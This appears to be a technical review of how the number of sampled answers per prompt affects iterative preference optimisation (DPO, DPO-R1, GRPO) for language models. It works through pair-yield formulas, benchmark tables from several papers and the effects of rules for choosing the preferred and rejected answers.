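# Sampling budgets in iterative preference optimisation: diminishing returns, distribution shift and policy collapse

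## Iterative preference optimisation and what the sampling budget controls

Iterative preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between its own answers. The model answers each prompt several times, a program or a second model scores the answers, and a training step makes the better-scoring answers more probable relative to the worse ones. This cycle, called a round, then repeats with the updated model. Researchers apply the method after the model has learned from large amounts of text and, usually, after some tuning on instructions. They first used it to make chat models more helpful and later to improve reasoning. Mathematics is the usual test case because a short program can compare a final answer with an answer key.

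The sampling budget N is the number of answers the model generates for each prompt when researchers build the training data. Published work commonly uses values between 2 and 30. Much of the appeal of raising N is that it requires only more computing time, not new problems or labels. The effect of the extra answers on the training data depends on the kind of score and the rule for picking answers to compare.

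### One problem through one round

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) illustrate their method in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* with a problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The task is to find how many clips Natalia sells in total if she sells 48 in April and half as many in May. The answer is 72.

Suppose N is 4. The language model being trained, called the policy because it can be treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, writes four solutions with their reasoning. Sampling is random, so the solutions differ. Say two end in 72, one ends in 24 because it stops after May's sales, and one ends in 144 because it doubles where it should halve. A verifier, here a program that compares the final number with the answer key and ignores the reasoning, passes two answers and fails two. The training script then picks one passing answer as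 "chosen" and one failing answer as "rejected" to form a preference pair.

A pair needs at least one passing and one failing answer, so if all four answers had passed, or all four had failed, the problem would drop out of the round.

Training on the pairs from all the problems produces a new policy. This policy generates the next four answers to the clips problem, and a frozen copy of it becomes the reference policy for measuring change during the next update. *LegalDrill* (2026), which covers legal reasoning in small models, describes this loop as existing practice, with a stronger teacher model as an alternative source of answers.

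### The DPO update

The training step is usually direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. In the earlier standard method, developers first used human comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives an answer a continuous score. They then used reinforcement learning to raise that score, with a penalty to keep the policy close to its starting point. The penalty was a constant β times the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far one probability distribution is from another.

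Rafailov and colleagues started from a known result about this objective. The best possible policy gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), up to a normalising factor. Solved for the reward, the formula says that an answer's reward equals β times the log of the ratio between its new and its reference probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two answers to the same prompt that extra term cancels. The policy can therefore take the place of the reward model, and one loss does the work of both stages:

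$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

$$\text{where}\quad \hat r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w the chosen answer and y_l the rejected one. π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the policy, with parameters θ, assigns to the whole answer y, and π_ref is the same quantity for the reference policy. 𝒟 is the set of pairs and 𝔼 the average over it. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference; 0.1 is a common setting.

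The difference of logs in r̂(x,y) is the log ratio of the answer's new probability to its reference probability. Rafailov and colleagues treat r̂ as an implicit reward, positive when training has made the answer more likely than it was under the reference policy. The gradient of the loss is then

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\Big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\Big)\right]$$

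The difference in the large brackets raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(…) in front is the pair's weight. With β = 0.1, if training has moved the chosen answer's log ratio 10 nats above the rejected answer's, the implicit rewards differ by 1 and the weight is 0.27. At 30 nats the weight is 0.05. If the chosen answer's log ratio is instead 10 nats below, the weight is 0.73. Pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order therefore dominate the update. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

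Here, "in the right order" means ordered by the implicit reward, which measures how the policy has changed from the reference policy. The two are the same model at the start of each round, so every pair starts with a weight of one half, even a pair on a problem that the policy solves nine times in ten. Because each new reference resets the weights, they do not screen out easy problems from one round to the next. An easy problem drops out only when all its sampled answers are correct, since a pair needs one correct and one incorrect answer.

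The loss also depends only on the difference between the two log ratios, so it can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer loses probability faster. Pang and colleagues saw this on GSM8K and added a term that directly rewards making the chosen answer more likely. After one round, their model scored 73.1% with the term and 61.8% without it.

### Four quantities that go by the name of budget

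"More sampling" can mean more answers per prompt, more pairs per prompt, more prompts or more rounds. Published runs set these four quantities very differently. Pang and colleagues trained on GSM8K, the ARC science questions and the MATH competition problems. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared several values of N on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

| Run | Answers per prompt (N) | Pairs per prompt | Prompts per round | Rounds |
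|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, GSM8K | 30 | 10 | about 7,500 | 4 |
| Pang and colleagues, ARC | 30 | 20 | about 7,700 | 3 |
| Pang and colleagues, MATH | 20 | 15 | about 7,500 | 3 |
| Rao and colleagues | 2, 4, 8 or 16 | 1 | 40,000 | 4 |

The number of answers generated is N times the number of prompts times the number of rounds. With 40,000 prompts, each round generates 80,000 answers at N = 2 and 640,000 at N = 16, which over four rounds comes to 320,000 and 2.56 million. The GSM8K run used an N almost twice as large as 16 but needed only about 225,000 answers a round, because it had fewer than a fifth as many prompts. Processing time grows more slowly than the number of answers. Rao and colleagues measured a five- to sixfold increase in time per prompt between N = 2 and N = 16, for eight times the answers.

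Using more pairs per prompt requires no extra generation, since the pairs only recombine existing answers, but it is a poor substitute for another round. When Pang and colleagues doubled the pairs in their first round on GSM8K, accuracy rose from 73.1% to 74.8%. A second round with fresh answers from the updated policy reached 78.0%.

The number of prompts per round also involves a trade-off. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) split a collection of 790,000 problems into parts and used around 160,000 per round, on the grounds that training on all of them at once makes it harder to keep the policy from shifting. With a smaller collection of 300,000, it used all the prompts in every round and stopped when accuracy no longer improved much.

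### Which prompts, or which answers

Suppose the scorer is a verifier that returns only pass or fail, and the training script picks at random among the passing answers. Because all the answers are independent draws from one policy, a random passing answer to the clips problem has the same distribution whether it comes from a pool of 2 or a pool of 16. The larger pool changes the chance that the problem gives a pair, but it does not make the chosen answer better.

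Let p be the pass rate, the probability that one sampled answer passes. The chance that N sampled answers include both a pass and a failure is 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N. For a hard problem with p = 0.05, that is about 10% at N = 2 and 56% at N = 16. An easy problem with p = 0.95 gives the same figures, because failing answers are as rare there as passing answers are on the hard problem.

Wrong answers do run short in practice. Even with 30 answers per question on ARC, Pang and colleagues got about 20,000 pairs in the first round, 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third, because the improved policy no longer made mistakes on many of the questions. The number fell in the last round even though they had raised the sampling temperature, which makes answers more varied. Whether a given N yields both right and wrong answers also depends on how well the problems match the model. *RIFT* (2026), which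 introduces a method for learning from both kinds of answer, reports the share of problems with mixed outcomes among 8 answers. On MATH, the share fell from 84.7% to 32.4% as models grew. On NuminaMath, a much larger collection that includes olympiad problems, it was as high as 86.6%.

Rao and colleagues' runs on Llama-3.1-8B show the effect on a whole training set. With 40,000 prompts per round, N = 2 produced an average of 5,246 pairs and N = 16 produced 16,241. Sampling eight times as many answers therefore produced only about three times as many pairs, and the number of answers sampled per pair rose from roughly 15 to 39. Most of the pairs at N = 16 would not have existed at N = 2, and these additional pairs come disproportionately from problems the policy almost always fails or almost always solves.

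A reward model gives continuous scores, so two answers rarely tie and nearly every prompt yields a pair even at N = 2. If the highest-scoring answer is chosen, a larger N keeps the prompts the same but makes the chosen answers rarer and higher-scoring. The best of N answers falls on average at the N/(N + 1) quantile of the policy's own score distribution, which is the 67th percentile for N = 2 and the 94th for N = 16. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, built their data this way from 120,000 chat prompts, with the top-scoring answer as chosen and a random one as rejected.

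The type of scorer also affects how a larger sampling budget introduces scoring errors. With a verifier, the added risk comes from hard problems that enter the training set only because more answers were sampled. A passing answer to one of these problems is more often a false positive (a wrong answer that the verifier accepts). When a reward model is used to choose the highest-scoring answer, any prompt can produce an answer whose score is too high, and a larger pool gives more chances to find one.

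The division is less clear in practice. Pang and colleagues used a pass/fail check but took up to 20 pairs per prompt, reusing answers when there were too few correct or wrong ones. A problem with two correct answers and ten pairs would repeat each correct answer five times, so a larger N also adds variety within a prompt. On GSM8K, they included the human-written solution among the correct answers, so even hard problems had at least one. N therefore affected which problems gave pairs only by changing the supply of wrong answers.

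### How the practice developed

By early 2024, several groups had alternated sampling and DPO, mostly to improve general instruction following. Pang and colleagues report that these methods brought moderate gains or even losses on reasoning tasks. Their own version defined preference pairs by whether the final answer was correct. Over four rounds, it raised Llama-2-70B-Chat's accuracy on GSM8K from 55.6% to 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%, with most of the gain in the first round. They do not justify their choice of N = 30 samples per problem. Most later public experiments use much smaller models, with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

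*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) gives a reason for increasing N, the number of attempts sampled per prompt. A preference pair needs both a correct and an incorrect attempt, and difficult problems take more attempts to get a correct one, so a larger N yields pairs for more of the prompts. The paper tested N = 6, 12 and 30 on a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model.

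Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) published Online-DPO-R1, usually shortened to DPO-R1, in February. After DeepSeek-R1-Zero succeeded using reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, they asked whether simpler algorithms would work with the same kind of reward. They started from the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, used no neural reward model, and paired the highest-reward answer among N with the lowest. Rao and colleagues, who use DPO-R1 as their baseline, treat N = 8 as its standard setting and N = 16 as the more compute-intensive version.

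Unlike *Building Math Agents*, Rao and colleagues attribute large pools to the belief that more exploration yields better positive examples. That reasoning makes sense when a reward model scores the answers. When answers only pass or fail, all passing answers tie for the highest score, and Rao and colleagues pick the correct and incorrect answers at random. For DPO-R1 in this form, coverage of the prompt set is the better justification for a large N.

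### GRPO, the online comparison

Iterative DPO trains for a while on a large pool of answers, whereas online reinforcement learning samples new answers from the policy far more often. On reasoning tasks, the online method that researchers most often compare with iterative DPO is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and raises or lowers each answer's probability accordingly. If one answer in four passes, the average is 0.25, so the passing answer gets +0.75 and each failing answer gets −0.25 (GRPO normally also divides by the group's standard deviation). GRPO updates on every answer, whereas DPO uses only those in its pairs. But if a group's answers all pass or all fail, each gets zero, so GRPO also needs mixed outcomes. The Interconnects newsletter essay *Recent reasoning research*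 describes GRPO as closely related to older algorithms and derived from proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It identifies training on many answers per prompt, instead of one, as what is new for reasoning. The pools are small; *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) drew 4 answers to each of 1,024 prompts per iteration, or 4,096 answers, compared with 640,000 in a DPO-R1 round at N = 16. Frequent sampling still adds to training time. In a logical-reasoning experiment on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, *Learning Planning-based Reasoning by Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing* (2024) reports under 16 hours of training for DPO-based methods and over 40 for PPO and GRPO on the same four GPUs.

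## What more samples per prompt add, and where accuracy levels off

With a pass/fail verifier, sampling more answers per prompt (a larger N) yields pairs for more prompts, but each extra answer adds fewer prompts than the one before. The additional pairs may not make the trained model more accurate. In most experiments that vary N, accuracy stops rising between 2 and 12 answers per prompt, and for one model it falls slightly.

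### The probability of a mixed outcome

For a prompt with pass rate p, the chance of a mixed outcome is what remains after subtracting the cases where all N answers pass or all N fail:

$$P_N = 1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$$

Adding one more answer raises this probability by

$$P_{N+1} - P_N = p^N(1-p) + (1-p)^N\,p$$

The first term is the chance that N answers all pass and the next one fails, and the second is the chance that N answers all fail and the next one passes. An extra answer therefore helps only if the earlier ones all passed or all failed, which becomes less likely as N grows. For any p strictly between 0 and 1, the third answer adds half as much as the second, and each later answer adds less than the one before.

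The table shows the chance of a mixed outcome for four pass rates.

| Pass rate p | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 88% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 32% | 59% | 83% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 19% | 34% | 56% | 81% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 4% | 8% | 15% | 28% |

At p = 0.05, each extra answer adds about 4.5 percentage points between N = 2 and N = 4, 3.8 between 4 and 8, 2.8 between 8 and 16, and 1.5 between 16 and 32. The decline is slow because eight answers to a prompt this hard still have a 66% chance of all failing. At p = 0.5, the eight extra answers from N = 8 to N = 16 add less than one point in total.

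Doubling N has the largest effect on prompts with a pass or failure rate near 0.7/N, where it adds only about 25 percentage points. Going from 8 to 16 answers mostly brings in prompts that the policy solves about one time in 12. Going from 16 to 32 brings in those it solves about one time in 24, but requires twice as many additional answers.

### From one prompt to a whole training set

The yield of a training set depends on how pass rates vary across its prompts, so the average can mislead. In the first round of *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, 47% of the sampled solutions were correct. Six answers per prompt included both correct and incorrect ones on 60% of the prompts, whereas they would have done so on 97% if every prompt had a pass rate of 0.47. The policy solved some problems nearly always and others nearly never, which left much more to gain from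 extra answers. Coverage rose to 83.0% with 12 answers and 92.5% with 30. The gain per extra answer still shrank quickly, from almost 4 percentage points between 6 and 12 answers to about half a point between 12 and 30.

A larger N can add few preference pairs when a stronger model is sampled on the same problems. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) trained models on formal logic problems whose solutions a program can check. Before that training, models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters each tried 7,254 problems four times. The 4-billion model had mixed outcomes on 2,379 problems, the 9-billion model on 970 and the 27-billion model on 153. The largest model solved 7,088 of the problems on all four tries. It would presumably fail some of those if it tried them more often, but if it fails a problem one time in a hundred, 16 answers have only a 15% chance of including a failure. Such a model would need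 fewer samples to produce pairs from harder problems.

### Six, twelve and thirty answers

*Building Math Agents* made the earliest of these comparisons, in 2024. Its Gemma model had up to six turns to solve each problem, and could write Python code and read the output. The experiment split 60,000 prompts into three disjoint sets, one for each round, and paired one random correct solution with one random incorrect solution per prompt. After supervised fine-tuning but before preference training, the model scored 77.5% on GSM8K and 46.1% on MATH.

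| N | Prompts covered in round 1 | GSM8K after three rounds | MATH after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 82.0% | 49.2% |
| 12 | 83.0% | 83.5% | 51.2% |
| 30 | 92.5% | 83.9% | 51.2% |

Six answers per prompt gave most of the improvement. Raising N to 12 added 2 points on MATH, or about 100 of its 5,000 test problems. Raising it to 30 added nothing more on MATH and 0.4 points on GSM8K, which is about five of 1,319 problems and too few to distinguish from chance. Accuracy therefore levelled off while coverage still rose by more than nine points.

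One possible reason is that preference training mostly makes a model more consistent on problems it can already solve. *Building Math Agents* also measured how often at least one of n sampled solutions was correct. Training raised this figure when n was small, but beyond 16 samples the trained and untrained models performed about the same. *Sequent-Prover* found a similar pattern comparing DPO with supervised fine-tuning on a 4-billion-parameter model. Both versions solved 7,213 problems at least once in four tries, while only DPO solved another 25 and only fine-tuning another 8. DPO's most consistent gains were in reliability and the quality of the reasoning traces. If training works this way, pairs from problems that the policy solves once in 30 attempts may do little to improve its score on a single attempt.

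The source of the solutions also mattered. In the N = 30 run, 20 solutions came from the current model and 10 from the previous round's model, to keep the pool varied. When all 30 came from the current model, the final MATH score was 1.7 points lower, at 49.5%, close to the 49.2% of the N = 6 run with mixed sources. These are single runs, but the 1.7-point gap is nearly as large as the gain from doubling N from 6 to 12.

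### DPO-R1 with 2 to 16 answers

*PACE* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared four values of N on three models. It is the February version of a paper now titled *Mining or Synthesis?*, which reports somewhat different accuracies. Each run used 40,000 questions a round for four rounds. Accuracy is the plain average over five mathematics tests: MATH500, Minerva, College Math, OlympiadBench and AMC23.

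| | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairs | 5,246 | 9,692 | 13,224 | 16,241 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy (revised) | 21.7% | 21.1% | 20.6% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy (February) | 21.7% | 20.8% | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, pairs | 3,479 | 5,127 | 8,403 | 8,964 |
| Qwen3-4B, accuracy (February) | 56.9% | 57.8% | 57.8% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, pairs | 3,403 | 6,073 | 10,211 | 10,543 |
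| Qwen3-8B, accuracy (February) | 56.9% | 56.5% | 56.9% | 56.8% |

In the revised version, Qwen3-4B rises from 56.7% at N = 2 to 57.8% at N = 16, and Qwen3-8B rises from 56.7% to 56.9%. Only Llama's score falls.

Each additional pair took more answers to produce as N grew. On Llama, it took 18 additional answers between N = 2 and N = 4, 45 between 4 and 8, and 106 between 8 and 16. On the Qwen models, doubling N from 8 to 16 produced hardly any more pairs. The 320,000 extra answers per round gave 561 more pairs on Qwen3-4B and 332 on Qwen3-8B. On Qwen3-8B, each extra answer per prompt added about 1,000 pairs between N = 4 and N = 8, but only about 40 between N = 8 and N = 16. The mixed-outcome formula gives a much more gradual decline for any fixed mix of pass rates, so something else must have contributed. One possible cause is that the policies themselves differed, since the counts are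 averages over four rounds of training.

Most of the improvement came at N = 2. In the February version, Llama rose from 17.9% to 21.7% at N = 2, its highest score at any N. Qwen3-4B gained 1.7 points at N = 2 and another 1.2 by N = 16. Qwen3-8B gained 2.3 points at N = 2 and essentially nothing after that, measured from the 54.6% average of its five starting scores (the paper's table gives 49.6%).

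Rao and colleagues describe the Llama result as an inverse scaling law, in which more data lowers performance. They attribute it to wrong reasoning that passes the verifier and to training on answers the policy rarely produces. The decline is small for such a strong description. In the revised version, accuracy falls by 1.0 point between N = 2 and N = 16. In the February version, accuracy is lowest at N = 8 and then recovers more than half of the loss, and every trained Llama model still scores above the untrained one.

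Results on the individual tests also conflict. Between N = 2 and N = 16 in the February version, Llama lost 2.2 points on MATH500, 1.7 on College Math and 0.9 on OlympiadBench. It gained 0.3 on Minerva and 1.6 on AMC23, where the score rose at every step. The whole loss on MATH500 came between N = 2 and N = 4. A score of 36% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 points. Two models that answer the same questions share part of that error, but a difference of 2 or 3 points on this test is still weak evidence.

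The revised version reports standard deviations from tests with three random seeds. Its training settings list only one seed, 42, so the deviations may come from testing one trained model repeatedly rather than from training it several times. Four of the five benchmarks use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token, so repeated tests of one model should give nearly identical scores on them. If the deviations do come from repeated testing, they understate how much the results would vary between training runs.

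Llama's starting score is another reason for doubt. Rao and colleagues measured 29.0% on MATH500 for the untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* reports 47.5% for the same model on the full MATH test. The two papers use different test questions and prompts, but 18 points is a large gap. Even the best DPO-R1 run on Llama, at 37.8%, scores below the other paper's untrained model. Some of the improvement from training may be in how Llama presents its final answer under this test set-up, and it is hard to know how N affects that.

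Rao and colleagues also tested Llama outside mathematics, at N = 2 and N = 8. Its average score across logical puzzles, programming, general knowledge and truthfulness was 53.5% before training, 54.8% with N = 2 and 54.0% with N = 8. They interpret the lower score at N = 8 as a loss of general ability. But both runs scored higher than the model had before training, and the 1.2-point difference in programming amounts to about two of the test's 164 problems.

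### A smaller model, chat and code

On Qwen3-0.6B, a larger N did help. Rao and colleagues had limited computing power, so they ran a single round on 7,500 MATH problems. With the model's thinking mode off, so that it answered without reasoning at length first, accuracy rose at every step in N, from 33.7% to 36.3%. With thinking on and N = 8, DPO scored 40.6% and GRPO 34.8%, though they note that one round on an easy problem set puts GRPO at a disadvantage.

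The larger Qwen3 models also ran with thinking off, and the DPO-R1 runs limited answers to 4,000 tokens. The plateau in these runs may not hold for models that reason at length, because longer solutions give more chances for both errors and corrections, which changes the pass rates.

For chat, *DCRM* (2025) raised N from 5 to 8 when building pairs for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat with a reward model. The model's two benchmark scores rose from 22.41 to 23.35 and from 17.20 to 17.89. *DCRM* interprets this as diminishing returns and suggests that sampling from a single model may limit how varied the answers are. The mixed-source result in *Building Math Agents* makes that explanation plausible, but two values of N cannot show where the scores level off, and both were still rising.

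Work on code has more often added training problems. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model for three rounds, adding a new collection of problems in each of the last two. The share of APPS programming problems it solved rose from 17.4% to 18.0% and then 19.1%. Each round also trained the model further, so the gain did not come only from the new problems.

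### Separating N from the amount of training

In the main DPO-R1 runs, a larger N also meant more training. Each round went through all its pairs twice in batches of 128. On Llama, that came to about 80 updates a round at N = 2 and about 250 at N = 16. The runs therefore differ in both their mix of prompts and their number of updates.

Rao and colleagues separated the two by training Llama on exactly 5,000 pairs at every N. In the revised version, accuracy was 21.3% at N = 2 and N = 4, and 21.4% at N = 8 and N = 16. They describe a regression at N = 16, but these results don't show one. The description fits the February version slightly better, where accuracy rose from 21.7% to 22.2% and 22.3%, then fell to 22.0% at N = 16, which was still higher than at N = 2.

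In both versions, Llama did better when most of the pairs at high N were left out. In the revised version, it scored 21.4% with 5,000 pairs and 20.7% with all of them at N = 16, and 21.4% and 20.6% at N = 8. The February version has the same pattern with larger gaps. If the 5,000 pairs were a random subset, they contained the same proportion of hard prompts and faulty answers as the full set. In that case, the number of updates is a more likely cause of the decline than the quality of the average pair. Faulty answers could still contribute, since they might do noticeable damage only after many updates.

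The N = 16 run in the February version fits the same explanation. It scored 21.7% after its first round, matching the N = 2 run's final score, and 21.1% after its fourth. The Qwen3-0.6B experiment had one round and at most 7,500 pairs, which is fewer than 120 updates if it used the same batch size and two passes. It probably stopped well before extra training could hurt, so it shows that more pairs help a model that has had little training, not that a large N helps in general.

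*Building Math Agents* dealt with the problem differently, by testing the model on 1,000 reserved prompts every 50 updates and keeping the best version, which usually came between 150 and 600 updates. A larger N then supplied more pairs without forcing the model to train on all of them, and accuracy did not fall at any N. The plateau in accuracy between 12 and 30 answers per prompt is the best evidence for saturation. The flat Qwen3-8B results are consistent with it, although training length changed along with N in those runs.

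Overtraining does not fully explain Llama's drop in accuracy. The drop had already appeared at N = 4, with 9,692 pairs a round, while Qwen3-8B trained on more than 10,000 without a clear loss. Either this training harms Llama more, or the drop is partly noise. Repeating the Llama runs with several training seeds and the same number of updates at every N would help show which. On present evidence, a large N with clean labels lowers accuracy by about one point on one 8-billion-parameter model, and the loss disappears when the number of pairs stays fixed.

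## Choosing the preferred and rejected answers from a larger pool

When a reward model scores the answers, a larger pool mainly changes which two form the pair. The usual rule takes the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. This works well with about five answers per prompt, but when researchers applied it to hundreds per prompt, four chat models stopped improving or got worse. The rejected answers seem to be the main cause.

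### How far the extremes move

Suppose the scores for one prompt follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The highest of N answers then has an expected score of μ + e_N σ, where

$$e_N = N\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\phi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz$$

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(z) is the probability that one answer scores below z. The formula multiplies the density of one answer's score at z by the probability that the other N − 1 scores fall below z, then by N because any of the answers could be the highest. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives a more general formula that includes this one as a special case. The lowest score has the same distribution reflected about zero.

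The table gives the extremes in standard deviations from the mean, using a polynomial fit from the online reference *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*.

| N | Expected highest | Expected lowest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +1.16 | −1.16 | 2.33 |
| 20 | +1.87 | −1.87 | 3.73 |
| 60 | +2.32 | −2.32 | 4.64 |
| 200 | +2.75 | −2.75 | 5.49 |
| 400 | +2.97 | −2.97 | 5.93 |

The first 195 extra answers raise the expected maximum by 1.58 standard deviations, and the next 200 raise it by only 0.22. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) describes this slow growth with the formula e_N ≈ (0.2069 ln ln N + 0.942)⁴, which agrees with the table to about 0.01.

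Answers this extreme are also rare. About one answer in eight scores above the expected maximum for a pool of five, but only about one in 670 scores above the expected maximum for a pool of 400. Real scores can be skewed or clustered, so these figures are only estimates of what a pool contains.

### The usual rule with 2 to 400 answers

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested the highest-against-lowest rule on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: two base models, first tuned on chat data, and two instruction-tuned models. In the main runs, each model generated between 5 and 200 answers per prompt, using prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions. The reward model ArmoRM scored the answers, and DPO then made one pass over the resulting pairs. Each prompt gave one pair at every N, so, unlike in the DPO-R1 runs, a larger pool did not mean more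 training.

The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares answers to 805 questions with those of a fixed baseline model. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. With small pools, the rule did well:

| Length-controlled win rate | Before DPO | N = 2 | N = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7.5% | 10.7% | 16.6% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 6.9% | 15.1% | 16.0% |
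| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 31.9% | 45.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 17.6% | 22.0% | 31.0% |

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, increasing the pool from two answers to five added 13 points. The score was 46.9% with 20 answers, 43.0% with 60, 43.1% with 200 and 42.0% with 400. Mistral-7B-v0.1 also declined, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 improved slightly before falling, and Llama-3-8B fluctuated without a clear trend.

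The three-point drop on Llama-3-8B-Instruct would be weak evidence on its own, because a win rate near 45% on 805 questions has a standard error of up to about 1.8 points. It is more convincing alongside the results for the other models and the much larger differences Xiao and colleagues found when they changed the selection rule but kept the pool fixed.

### Twenty-one pairings of seven score positions

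For each prompt, they generated 200 answers and calculated the mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ) of the scores. They then picked seven answers: the lowest, the highest, and the ones closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. The seven positions make 21 possible pairings, with the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They trained each of the four models on each pairing, which produced 84 trained models.

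The best results came from pairing a chosen answer at μ + 2σ or the maximum with a rejected answer at μ − 2σ. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, μ + 2σ with μ − 2σ gave 48.2%. Pairs with similar scores did poorly, and μ + 2σ with μ + σ gave only 34.6%. Still, none of the 84 models scored below its starting point.

A smaller set of runs on the same model, with 400 answers per prompt, shows the pattern in more detail. The entries are length-controlled win rates.

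| Rejected answer | Chosen: highest | Chosen: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| μ − σ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| μ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| μ + σ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4% | not applicable |

When the highest-scoring answer was preferred, performance was similar whether the rejected answer's score was average or two standard deviations below average. Rejecting the lowest-scoring answer instead lowered performance by seven points. If the scores are normally distributed, about nine of 400 answers fall below μ − 2σ, so this loss came from replacing roughly the ninth- or tenth-lowest answer with the lowest.

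Raising the chosen answer's score beyond μ + 2σ also made little difference. With 200 answers and the rejected answer at μ − 2σ, aiming for μ + 2σ, μ + 3σ, μ + 4σ or the maximum gave results between 48.1% and 48.3%. If scores are normally distributed, the best of about 27 answers is expected to reach μ + 2σ. The first few dozen samples should therefore provide most of the improvement in the chosen answer, at least on this model. Beyond that, a higher score may partly reflect the reward model's mistakes.

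Some recent methods filter pairs, but only to remove those that are too similar. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026), which trains models to reframe how people explain events, pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. It requires a score difference of at least 0.5 and drops near-duplicates, but sets no maximum difference. This suits small pools, where pairs are more likely to be too similar than too different. In a pool of hundreds, almost every pair chosen this way would pass the filter.

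### Best of N against the worst of five

As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues propose using the lowest-scoring of five randomly sampled answers as the rejected answer and the highest-scoring of all N as the chosen one. As N grows, the chosen answer improves while the rejected answer stays at the same level. Win rates generally rose from N = 5 to N = 200 on all four models, though the gains sometimes shrank and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate dropped slightly between N = 100 and N = 200. With a different reward model, Skywork, the win rate rose and then levelled off.

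They compare the new rule with the usual one on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and include scores that Meng, Xia and Chen published in 2024. Arena-Hard is a separate test of 500 difficult technical queries.

| Rule and source | N | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest against lowest, published in 2024 | 5 | 48.2% | 47.5% | 35.2% |
| Highest against lowest, Xiao and colleagues | 5 | 45.2% | 47.9% | not reported |
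| Highest against lowest, Xiao and colleagues | 400 | 42.0% | 42.0% | 34.5% |
| New rule, Xiao and colleagues | 400 | 49.1% | 50.2% | 37.3% |

The new rule recovers the seven points that the usual rule loses at N = 400, but it improves little on a small pool. With 400 answers per prompt, it scored 0.9 points above the published five-answer result, a gain well within the error of the test, and 3.9 points above the five-answer result from the same group. Using 400 answers means generating and scoring 4 million answers for every 10,000 prompts, instead of 50,000. Changing the loss raised the score more, since the 2024 work also reported 53.7% with five answers and SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy.

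The result at N = 400 may not come from the worst-of-five rule. Its length-controlled win rate (49.09%) and raw win rate (50.23%) are the same as those of the run that paired the highest-scoring answer with the one nearest μ − 2σ. Either the two rules gave identical win rates or, more likely, the comparison reuses that run.

The difference matters because the lowest-scoring of five answers is a poor estimate of μ − 2σ, although Xiao and colleagues call it an effective proxy. If scores are normally distributed, it averages only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean and falls below μ − 2σ on about 11% of prompts. A pool would need about 27 answers for its lowest score to average two standard deviations below the mean.

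The rule can still work, because answers scoring anywhere from the mean to μ − 2σ were reasonable choices for the rejected answer. When the highest-scoring answer was the chosen one, rejecting an answer at μ − σ came within a point of the best result, and the worst of five answers usually falls close to μ − σ. The rule's main advantage is probably that it avoids the bottom of a large pool, but picking a rejected answer at random would usually avoid it too.

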